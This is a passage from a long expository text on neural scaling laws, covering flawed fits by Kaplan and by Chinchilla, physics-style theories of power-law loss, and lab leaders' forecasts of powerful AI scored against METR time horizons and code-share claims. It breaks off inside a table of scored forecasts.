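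The batch size caused a similar problem. With half a million tokens per step, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed the learning rate schedule as the explanation, but lowering the learning rate to suit each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.5 without lowering it at all.

The quality of the fit did not reveal these errors. On RefinedWeb, the least accurate exponent had the highest R². Two of the errors also happened to cancel out in the plot of loss against compute, because poor settings made the loss of small models too high while the missing final layer made their compute look too low. The curves from the original and fully corrected settings therefore nearly coincide, which helps explain why the 2020 compute law looked so clean.

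Pearce and Song explained the gap mostly with algebra. If a Transformer keeps the same proportions as it grows, most of its parameters increase with the cube of its width, while the embedding table increases in proportion to the width. If *N* is the number of parameters outside the table, the total is *N* + ω*N*^(1/3). From the sizes of DeepMind's models, they estimated that ω was about 47,500, which makes the table as large as the rest of the network when the rest has about 10 million parameters.

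Pearce and Song put this relation into the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and found that the best size, counted without the embedding table, does not follow a power law. Over the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues trained, though, a fitted power law had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to their 0.73. Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models with up to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with the table counted and 0.74 without it.

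Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap to counting, while Porian and colleagues found a separate and substantial effect from the warm-up. The second account is probably closer to the truth, because its experiments used about a thousand times as much compute, roughly the scale of the 2020 study. Both groups found an exponent near 0.5 even for small models once they had corrected the counting and tuned the learning rate.

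### An error in the correction

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, found a mistake in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted. They reconstructed 245 of the runs from a published chart, taking each dot's position from the coordinates in the file and its loss from its colour. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got quite different constants.

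The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. The paper also gave an implausibly narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would need about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. One of the lead authors later confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop before it found the best values. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13 per cent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

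The refitted formula gives an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. The original formula had favoured smaller models largely because of a bug. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed this tendency and reasonably attributed it to a curve in the data at high budgets and to the extra weight the fit gave to larger runs.

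The refitted constants also show why Chinchilla did better than Gopher. Gopher's predicted loss is a floor of 1.82 nats, plus 0.05 from its finite size and 0.13 from its short training. Chinchilla has the same floor, plus about 0.08 from each source. The predicted total falls only from 2.00 to 1.97, a little over 1 per cent, but Chinchilla scored nearly 8 points higher on MMLU. These losses are extrapolations, since the formula was fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues warn that at 10²⁶ operations or more, their fit is consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

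### How scaling fits go wrong

Other scaling papers had similar lapses. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a quantified law. Only 28 described how they had fitted the curve, 19 came with analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or saved models needed to repeat the fit. Fifteen did not explain how they had counted parameters or compute, the choice that had misled Kaplan and colleagues. Most papers that stated their number of data points had fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and researchers do not agree on how far beyond the data a law remains reliable.

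The survey wrongly reports that Kaplan and colleagues wanted data to grow as model size to the power 0.74 when compute is the constraint. That exponent was for avoiding overfitting. Their advice for limited compute implies an exponent of 0.27/0.73, or about 0.37.

Even the best formula is uncertain. The 2022 formula adds separate terms for size and data, so extra data lower the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In the 2020 formula, the effect of extra data depends on the model's size. *Skaling* (2026) combines this interaction with the exponents from 2022. On one set of runs, the two formulas had similar R² values (0.998 for the combined formula and 0.995 for the 2022 one), but the combined formula made about half the error within the range of the data (0.41 against 0.77). In a harder test, far outside the range of a more limited selection of those runs, the combined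 formula's error was 1.57 and the 2022 formula's was 9.82. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper may have been more accurate about the shape of the formula than about the exponents.

Quite different formulas can fit the same data almost equally well, a difficulty that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The paper cites Czech and colleagues (2026), who report systematic biases in the parabolas of the fixed-budget method, one of the two methods that the bug had not affected.

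Power laws also fail when a score has a ceiling. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 models on recorded speech and compared them with models trained on text. Scores on tests of grammar and story comprehension rose as a power law of compute and then began to level off. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where there may be no next-token loss to measure. Li and colleagues note that researchers have used Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against one another, and scores from a reward model, a network that judges answers. If the measure is a success rate, a curve that flattens, such as an S-shape, is a better choice than a power law, which would eventually predict a score above 100 per cent.

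### Spending more than the optimum on training

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule of twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising the training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers also have to pay to run the model, and this cost rises with its size. Some therefore train a small model on far more text than the rule suggests, paying more for training so that the model is cheaper to run.

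Under the refitted formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training it would take about 30 per cent more compute, but each use would take about half as much. A developer who expects many users would accept that trade. The advice from 2020 favoured larger models trained on fewer tokens, partly because it left out the compute needed to run them.

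### Was it a physicist's mistake?

The evidence suggests that physicists' liking for clean lines and habit of dropping terms that seem too small to matter explain only part of the 2020 error. In the RefinedWeb experiments, the exponent fell by 0.34 between the 2020 settings and the corrected ones. Counting the final layer, which had been left out, accounted for 0.13 of this. The other 0.21 came from changes to the warm-up, batch size and learning rate. The shares might change if the corrections were made in a different order, but tuning errors would probably still account for much of the total.

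One piece of physics-style reasoning held up. Kaplan and colleagues had used the 2018 theory of batch size to correct the exponent for model size from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate directly, keeping the old compute count and warm-up, and got 0.717. However, they also found that very small batches hurt performance, which the theory does not predict.

It is also unclear whether outsiders to physics made the corrections. The 2024 papers list affiliations, including Tel Aviv University, the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and MIT, but not degrees. At least one correction came from physicists, since Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Henighan were among those who added the floor in 2020.

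Other teams have made similar omissions. Pearce and Song list seven studies that left the embedding table out of their parameter or compute counts, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2024, Shen and colleagues dropped the table and "other subleading terms". They also left out the floor to make their models easier to compare. For an ordinary Transformer, they found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.71 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.51. These exponents add up to 1.22, but they should add up to about 1 because compute is roughly proportional to size times data.

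A physics background probably misled Kaplan's group more in interpreting the agreement between different kinds of data. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.64 and 0.75 for images, video, maths and text, and called the exponents "nearly universal". In physics, the same exponent in very different materials often points to a common underlying law. Here, a shared method explains much of the agreement. Porian and colleagues point out that the 2020 studies had the same faults in their compute counts and warm-ups. When Cuervo and Marxer fitted the 2022 formula to speech, they got an exponent of about 0.5.

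## Physicists' explanations of why loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws without a theory to explain them. Kaplan tried to supply one within months, and other physicists have tried since. Many mechanisms produce a straight line on log-log axes, so a useful theory must also predict the slope, ideally before anyone has measured it, because theorists who already know the slope can usually find assumptions that lead to it.

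### Cutting the data into cells

A picture contains thousands of numbers, but pictures of handwritten digits differ in far fewer independent ways. The number of those ways is the *intrinsic dimension* of the data, *d*, and the curved surface the data occupy is the *data manifold*. Sharma and Kaplan, who worked in the same department at Johns Hopkins, assumed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) that a trained network finds this surface, cuts it into cells and makes a separate simple prediction in each cell.

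If each cell has side *s*, covering the surface takes about *s*^(−*d*) cells. The number of cells is proportional to the number of parameters *N*, so *s* shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*). Inside each cell, the network approximates the true function by a straight line or flat plane, and the error is proportional to *s*². Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, or *s*⁴. The loss therefore falls as *N*^(−4/*d*).

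With *d* = 8, the exponent is 0.5. Halving the side of the cells takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the loss by a factor of 16. With *d* = 50, the same halving takes about 10¹⁵ times as many parameters, which would explain why the lines stay straight over such a wide range of sizes. The exponent can be larger than 4/*d* because a network can learn faster when the data have extra simple structure.

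Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial problems. They built random "teacher" networks whose answers depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to copy them. The exponents were close to the predicted 4/*d*, with *d* measured separately from the distances between the students' internal activations. They then changed the loss from the square of the error to its *p*th power, for which the theory predicts 2*p*/*d*, and the measured exponents agreed. When a teacher added a function of three inputs to a function of six others, the exponent depended only on the larger of the two dimensions, as they had expected.

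The theory fit language less well. The known exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the final layer of a small GPT-2 model. That satisfies the inequality, though they wrote that an equality "would have been more exciting". Their method usually underestimates dimensions above 20, so the true gap is probably larger. The first layer gave 50 to 80, a range that includes 53, but they did not count this result because they saw no good reason to trust it. They also measured a dimension of only about 7 within a single passage, so text may not have a single dimension.

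Mathematicians already had much of the argument. Hutter (2021) pointed out in *Learning Curve Theory* that earlier work on approximating functions had derived errors that fall as a power of model size, with an exponent inversely proportional to the dimension of the data. Hutter wrote that Sharma and Kaplan had not known of this work, although they had called the ideas behind their theory "textbook". Their contribution was to replace the dimension of the raw data with one measured inside the network, and to test the result.

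### Limits from resolution and from noise

Kaplan and Sharma then worked with three Google researchers to extend the argument to the amount of data. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer et al., 2021), they considered a very large model that fits all its training examples exactly. With *D* examples on a *d*-dimensional surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as *D*^(−1/*d*), so the loss again falls as a power law, with an exponent of about 4/*d*. They called this regime *resolution-limited* because the loss depends on how finely the model can resolve the surface.

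They also described a *variance-limited* regime. If the model stays the same size while the data grow without limit, the loss approaches a final value. The gap between the loss and that value comes from the random choice of training examples. Averaging over *D* examples reduces the resulting variance in proportion to 1/*D*, so the exponent is 1 for any data and any network. The same argument gives an exponent of 1 for the width of a network trained on a fixed dataset.

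To test it, Bahri and colleagues trained networks of around a thousand parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on around a hundred examples. They found exponents very close to 1 across several datasets and network designs. As far as they knew, nobody had shown this kind of data scaling in deep networks on realistic data before. However, a review of safety research, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), considers the variance-limited regime of limited relevance because developers of language models increase data and model size together. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls an exponent of 1 "trivial" and disputes that the regimes are separate. In the linear models it analyses, there is always one bottleneck quantity, which has a resolution-limited exponent, while the others have an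 exponent of 1.

The evidence was weaker in the resolution-limited regime, which matters more in practice. The formula worked in teacher-student experiments, but Bahri and colleagues described the match on standard image datasets as "less clear". They also found that merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task.

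They reported no tests on language models, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still found it unclear how such theories apply to these models. Some researchers now use the formula in reverse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fitted a data exponent of 0.54 to its chemistry models and inferred a dimension of at least 7.4. This is reasonable if one already trusts the theory, but it doesn't test the theory unless someone measures the dimension separately.

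### Learning skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu, Tegmark and a colleague (2023) started from the contents of the data instead of its geometry. They assumed that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, each of which a network either has or lacks. They called these *quanta*, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. In their model, the network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law.

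Suppose the *k*th skill is used with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.5. Each skill takes up 1,000 parameters, and the network needs 10 examples of a skill to learn it. The loss is 1 nat above its floor when the network lacks the skill and at the floor when it has it, so the average loss above the floor is the total frequency of the skills the network has not learned. If the network has learned the first *n* skills, the sum of 1/*k*^1.5 over the remaining skills is about 2/√*n*, and dividing by 2.61, the sum over all skills, gives their total frequency.

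| Skills learned | Parameters needed | Training examples needed | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 26,000 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 26 million | 0.0077 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 26 billion | 0.00077 |

Each row has 100 times the parameters of the row above and a tenth of the loss, so the exponent for size is 0.5. The same improvement takes 1,000 times the data, because rarer skills need more data to appear ten times, so the exponent for data is one third. In general, if the skills' frequencies fall as 1/*k*^(α+1), the exponent is α for size and α/(α+1) for data.

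Hutter, at DeepMind, had already derived the same exponent for data from an even simpler model. His learner memorises every item it sees and makes mistakes only on new ones. If the frequencies of the items follow a power law, so does the error. If there is a finite number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially, and the researchers who told Kaplan that learning converges exponentially would have been right. Hutter also argued that ordinary models with a fixed number of parameters give exponents of 0.5 or 1, and that smaller exponents require data of unlimited complexity.

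Michaud and colleagues checked their theory on an artificial task containing 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network has to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This may explain how new abilities can appear abruptly while the loss curve shows nothing unusual. The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For training steps, it gave 0.29 but the measured value was 0.45, because the network learned rare puzzles faster than expected.

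For language, they used the openly available Pythia models. Loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083 after they left out the largest model, which did not fit the trend. The frequencies of the skills should then fall with a slope of −1.083. To find skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. They also found that the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of just one, so most tokens would have to depend on many skills.

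The theory also implies that the exponent for data is always smaller than the one for size, which is a better test. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for size implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues found the published exponents too messy to settle the matter. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents were slightly closer to the theory than to equal exponents, but they came from the faulty fit that Epoch AI later corrected. With the refitted exponent of about 0.35 for size, the theory implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.43, well below the refit's 0.51.

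In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Michaud, Tegmark and others report that the quanta model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, and they propose a "Domino" model in which that exponent equals the one for network size. Both models give an exponent of zero when skill frequencies fall as 1/*k* with rank *k*, roughly as word frequencies do in ordinary text.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) raised a deeper objection in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, which studied artificial languages whose rules build sentences out of phrases and phrases out of smaller parts. The frequencies of the rules set the exponent when the task was to classify sentences, as the theory of skills would suggest, but affected only local details of the learning curve when the task was to predict the next token. Since language models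 are trained to predict the next token, this result casts doubt on any theory that derives the exponent from frequencies alone.

### Overlapping features

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied network width, the number of dimensions *m* a network uses to represent each token. They adapted a toy model from Anthropic in which a network has to store more features than it has dimensions. They controlled superposition, the overlap between features, by changing a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights.

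With little overlap, the network stores the *m* most common features and ignores the rest. The loss is the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues, and the exponent of the power law depends on the data. With heavy overlap, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with *m* perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/*m*. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/*m* unless the feature frequencies are very uneven.

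Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the vectors for different tokens in the output layer fell roughly as 1/*m*, and the exponent relating loss to width was 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the models of Hoffmann and colleagues. This is the most direct test of any of these theories on real language models, because the overlaps were measured separately from the loss. But both exponents are about two error bars below 1, and the fit allowed a different loss floor for each model family and test text. Vectors pointing in random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/*m* on average, so the overlaps show only that the vectors are well spread out.

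The theory does not give an exponent for the number of parameters, and that exponent depends on how much depth designers add as they widen a network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they did not solve their toy model mathematically. Models with 70 to 700 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, so Liu and colleagues expect the loss in that range to depend more on how well the layers process text than on how well the network represents it. They also suggest that training methods that encourage overlap could help small models match larger ones.

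### Which slope needs explaining

Sharma and Kaplan compared their theory with slopes fitted to the total loss, and so did Michaud and colleagues. In both theories, however, the power law describes the loss above a floor. The refitted formula of Hoffmann and colleagues includes a floor, and its exponent for size is about 0.35, more than four times as large. Repeating the comparisons with that figure gives quite different results:

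| Theory | Quantity inferred from the slope | Without a floor | With a floor | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | Dimension of the data | 53 | 11 | more than 90 (measured) |
| Michaud and colleagues | Slope of skill frequencies | −1.08 | −1.35 | −1.24, ± 0.2 or more (measured) |
| Liu and colleagues | Exponent for width | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1 (predicted) |

These figures are rough because the exponent of 0.35 comes from different models and text, but the floor still makes the gap in dimension much wider. The measured skill frequencies fit both slopes, so they are weak evidence for either. The superposition theory works only with the floor, which nobody has measured for language independently of these fits.

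### Universal exponents and a theory of learning

The only universal exponent in these theories is 1, which applies in the variance-limited regime and to the width of networks with heavy overlap. The other exponents depend on the dimension of the data or the frequencies in it. The Baidu measurements differed widely between words and images, which fits these theories better than it fits a single exponent. Hutter concluded that power laws are universal only in a weak sense, since his model can also produce other curves.

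*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares neural networks with people practising a skill and with aircraft factories, where each doubling of total output cuts the labour per aircraft by the same percentage. It attributes power laws to environments with many rare situations and exponential curves to uniform environments, which is close to Hutter's result. It also criticises earlier theorists for deriving learning curves from communication channels, radioactive decay and game theory, each convincingly, without arriving at a common theory. The explanations of neural scaling have not produced a common theory either.

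Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues, including Michaud, are more hopeful in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They list neural scaling laws alongside the laws of Kepler and Boyle as simple regularities that a deeper theory should explain. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". They are optimistic mainly because researchers can record every weight and update in a network, which is rarely possible in other complex systems. They want a theory that starts from first principles, makes quantitative predictions and has stated limits.

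The theories of scaling do not yet meet this standard. They take the dimension of the data or the frequencies of skills as given, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real data have "defied simple characterization". The mathematics also works best for unrealistic networks. Bahri and colleagues derived their regimes exactly for linear models, which very wide networks can resemble. But Simon and colleagues note that networks in that limit barely change their internal representations during training, so they miss much of what makes deep learning work. Other ways of taking the limit avoid this problem but are harder to solve. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among ten directions in which they hope for major progress in the coming years.

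## Forecasts that extend trend lines, by physics-trained lab leaders

The physicists who fitted the scaling laws used them to make forecasts without waiting for a theory to explain them. Several expect AI to match people at most intellectual work within a few years, mainly because the trend lines on their graphs have stayed straight so far. Some of the dates they gave have passed.

### The forecasts

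Dario Amodei expects an AI system that would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job a person can do at a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* calls this "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In March 2025 he said he was 70 or 80 per cent confident that it was two, three or perhaps four years away, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, said it could be two years away, Semafor reported.

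In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026, Amodei said he was 90 per cent sure of powerful AI within ten years and had a 50/50 "hunch" that it would take one to three. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for only another year or two.

| When Amodei said it | Time to powerful AI | Implied date |
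|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | "2026, maybe 2027", as he later summarised it | 2026–27 |
| March 2025 | Two to four years | 2027–29 |
| January 2026 | Perhaps two years | Early 2028 |
| Early 2026 | One to three years, at even odds | 2027–29 |
| June 2026 | A year or two more of scaling | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The earliest date has slipped by about a year since 2024. He had told Patel that he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two, so a further slip to 2028 would still be within the error he allowed for.

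He argues mainly from the trend's past success. He and his colleagues first measured the scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that the trends would hold for models costing up to $10 billion. In 2019, he says, models could barely write a coherent paragraph, yet his group expected them to write code and earn billions of dollars within five years. This was an achievement in forecasting, though he admits that he gave the idea only even odds then. He thinks the same arguments now point to powerful AI.

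Jared Kaplan is vaguer about dates. In his June 2025 talk he said AI might go from tasks that take minutes or hours to tasks that take days, weeks, months and years "over the next few years", according to CEO Interviews. He thought millions of AI models working together might eventually do in days or weeks what theoretical physicists do in fifty years. In December 2025 he told the Guardian that people would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful, as Booth (2025) reported in *'Ultimate risk'*.

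Dan Roberts made the most specific of these forecasts in a May 2025 talk, Sequoia Capital's *9 Years to AGI?* (2025). According to a Chinese transcript, Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), he described a calculation in quantum electrodynamics that OpenAI's o3 model had done in about a minute. Roberts took about three hours to check it, even though four of his textbooks contained it. He then extended a graph of the length of task that AI can complete, and concluded that in nine years a model could make a discovery like general relativity, which took Einstein eight years from 1907. He warned that people who make predictions about AI are always wrong.

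### From compute to ability

These forecasts depend on the inferences that more compute lowers the loss, a lower loss brings new abilities, better abilities allow longer tasks, and longer tasks change the economy. Roberts and Kaplan sometimes skip the early steps by extending the graph of task length directly. They still need a reason to expect that trend to continue, and they give more compute as the reason.

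The evidence is strongest for the step from compute to loss. Roberts showed the audience a chart from the launch of GPT-4, on which OpenAI had accurately predicted the model's final loss from much smaller training runs. But a forecast of loss only covers how well a model predicts the next token, and the scaling laws predict that loss will fall slowly. At the 2020 exponent of 0.05, tripling the compute every year would cut the loss by about 5 per cent a year.

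Amodei's June 2026 essay describes the scaling laws differently, as predicting "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". None of the published fits shows this. He was more careful with Patel, describing the returns as log-linear, meaning that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount to a score. Spending has grown exponentially, so a log-linear return would give steady progress over time. Progress would be exponential only if he measured ability in a unit that itself grows exponentially, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

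After a model has learned to predict text, developers now also train it by reinforcement learning. Patel objected that there is no publicly known scaling law for this stage. Amodei replied that other companies have published results showing that scores on maths contests rise log-linearly with training time, and that Anthropic sees the same on a wide range of tasks. Kaplan cited an older experiment by Andy Jones, who trained models to play the board game Hex and found straight lines when he plotted their playing strength against compute. Roberts, however, said that reinforcement learning and longer thinking time had forced researchers to discard the old meaning of scaling and work out a new one.

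When asked what would convince him that the curve was bending, Kaplan said that he mostly uses scaling laws to diagnose broken training, and that if he saw a bend he would first think his team had made a mistake. Many times in the previous five years when scaling had seemed to be broken, he said, "it was because we were doing it wrong". Gopher supports his view, since it fell off the line largely because DeepMind had trained it on too little text. Still, this attitude makes the law very hard to disprove from inside a laboratory, because engineers will only adjust runs that disappoint them.

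Researchers have disputed for longer whether a model's loss predicts its abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extending the small models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 did arithmetic at close to chance accuracy, and then accuracy jumped in the larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues had worried in 2020 that a smooth loss curve might hide changes of this kind.

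Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers marked the tests. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the marker gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with the same independent probability, its score is that probability to the fifth power:

| Accuracy on each token | Score on the whole answer |
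|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The left column might rise steadily over several generations of models while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the reported jumps appeared under a few all-or-nothing scores, and that many became smooth curves with partial credit.

They were right about the arithmetic, but their argument is of limited help to forecasters. People who use a model to do sums need every digit to be correct. To predict when a model will get the whole answer right, a forecaster has to find the underlying quantity that improves smoothly, measure it on small models and know how many steps the task requires. Researchers can do this for five-digit sums, but nobody has done it for running a company or discovering a law of physics. Small differences in loss can also matter a great deal,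 as Chinchilla's lead over Gopher showed.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tries to measure progress in a unit that people understand. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, then estimated the length of task, in human time, at which each AI model succeeds half the time. They plot this *time horizon* on a logarithmic scale, as Sohl-Dickstein explains in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*. METR gave the model Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This means the model had an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that it worked for that long itself.

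In 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kaplan and Roberts both relied on this figure. By June 2026, the doubling time was closer to four months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Eight years of full-time work is about 8 × 2,000 = 16,000 hours. Reaching that from a horizon of one hour takes 14 doublings, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. At seven months per doubling, that is 98 months, or a little over eight years. At four months per doubling, it is 56 months, or under five years. Roberts gave a figure of 16 doublings over nine years. Sixteen doublings fits the total number of hours in eight calendar years, about 70,000, which includes hours when Einstein wasn't working. METR counts only working time, so 14 is the better number.

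The correction matters much less than the doubling time, which matters less than whether a 16,000-hour horizon means anything. METR can time people on a five-hour programming task because most skilled people eventually finish it. Most skilled physicists given eight years in 1907 would not have found general relativity, so the task has no typical human completion time. Einstein's eight years are just the time taken by the one person who succeeded. A model that could do eight years of routine software maintenance would also have a 16,000-hour horizon, but it might not be able to discover anything.

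An audience member asked Kaplan why his graphs showed steady gains in loss but exponential gains in task length. Kaplan said he didn't know. He guessed that long tasks depend on noticing mistakes, so a model that catches one or two more of its errors might get twice as far before it is stuck, without being much more intelligent. He added that "those are just words".

His guess can be expressed as an error rate by assuming that a model makes fatal errors, ones it never catches, at a constant average rate. A horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes then corresponds to one fatal error in about seven hours of human-equivalent work. For a horizon of 16,000 hours, the model could make only one in about 23,000 hours, or more than eleven working years. Each doubling of the horizon halves the rate of fatal errors. The trend would continue if each halving were equally easy, and it would slow down if the remaining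 errors were harder to eliminate, such as choosing the wrong problem. The scaling laws are not enough to determine which is true.

The measurements have become less certain. In January 2026 METR moved to a new set of tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored about five hours and twenty minutes. In March it corrected its method, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May it had put Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, at 16 hours or more. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the measurements are now unreliable in the range the forecasts depend on.

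### From long tasks to economic change

Amodei thinks the models' abilities are growing exponentially and that their spread through the economy follows as a second exponential. He expects them to spread faster than any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast", because large companies need legal approval, security checks and training before they adopt anything. Patel called this explanation "cope". He argued that an AI system can read a company's files in minutes, so if it were really as good as a human worker, companies would find it easier to take on than a new employee.

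Even so, Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to see how AI companies could fail to earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030. He relied partly on Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or $10 billion in 2025. He acknowledged that this growth could not continue forever and guessed that it would slow in 2026.

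Amodei does not trust this step enough to order all the compute it would require. Another two years of tenfold growth would bring Anthropic's annual revenue to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To meet that demand, the company would have to order $1 trillion worth of compute a year in advance, and if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Patel suggested that ordering less was what someone would do if they thought powerful AI was ten years off. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but much less confident about when the revenue would follow, which might take one to five years.

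He also expects AI to raise economic growth to 10 or 20 per cent a year. Kaplan, in his 2025 talk, cited GDP growth as an example of a long-run trend that reliably predicts the future. They cannot both be right, since growth of 10 per cent a year would break the trend that Kaplan trusts, and a forecaster cannot tell from conflicting trend lines alone which one will break.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In his June essay, he had written that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. Unless regulators become much faster, which he wants, the drugs that meet the early end of his forecast would have to be in trials already.

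### How the forecasts have done

The best-known test of these forecasts is about code. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not name a company. The Information took him to mean all code everywhere, and on that reading he was plainly wrong.

A more generous reading limits the claim to Anthropic. About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" there and at some of its customers, but added that it held for many teams, not uniformly. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote closer to 50 per cent of the company's merged code on average. Merged code is the code that engineers add to a shared product, and the figure would be closer to 90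 per cent if it included scripts that people run once and throw away. Redwood Research expected AI's share of merged code to reach 90 per cent between 9 and 15 months after Amodei's forecast.

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company (Fortune, 2026). In a paper published in June, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at over 80 per cent, 14 months after Amodei's forecast. If the average really was still below 90 per cent, his forecast of 90 per cent in six months was wrong by at least eight months. The paper's figure is the company's most formal one, though outsiders still cannot check it, and it is lower than what its executives had said. That difference supports Redwood Research's earlier advice to trust precise official documents more than Amodei's offhand statements.

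The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of productivity. Amodei told Patel that people had misunderstood his claim, because a company can have AI write 90 per cent of its code and still need most of its engineers. He estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 per cent in total, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months before. Lines of code per engineer had grown to about eight times the level of a few years earlier. If both figures are roughly right, most of the extra code added little. Patel cited a study which found that experienced programmers who used AI tools felt faster but finished about 20 per cent less work. Amodei said that nobody at Anthropic had time to deceive themselves in that way.

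The forecasts that can be scored so far have a mixed record:

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: an hour's conversation with AI will be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person | 2026 | Correct, in Patel's judgement |
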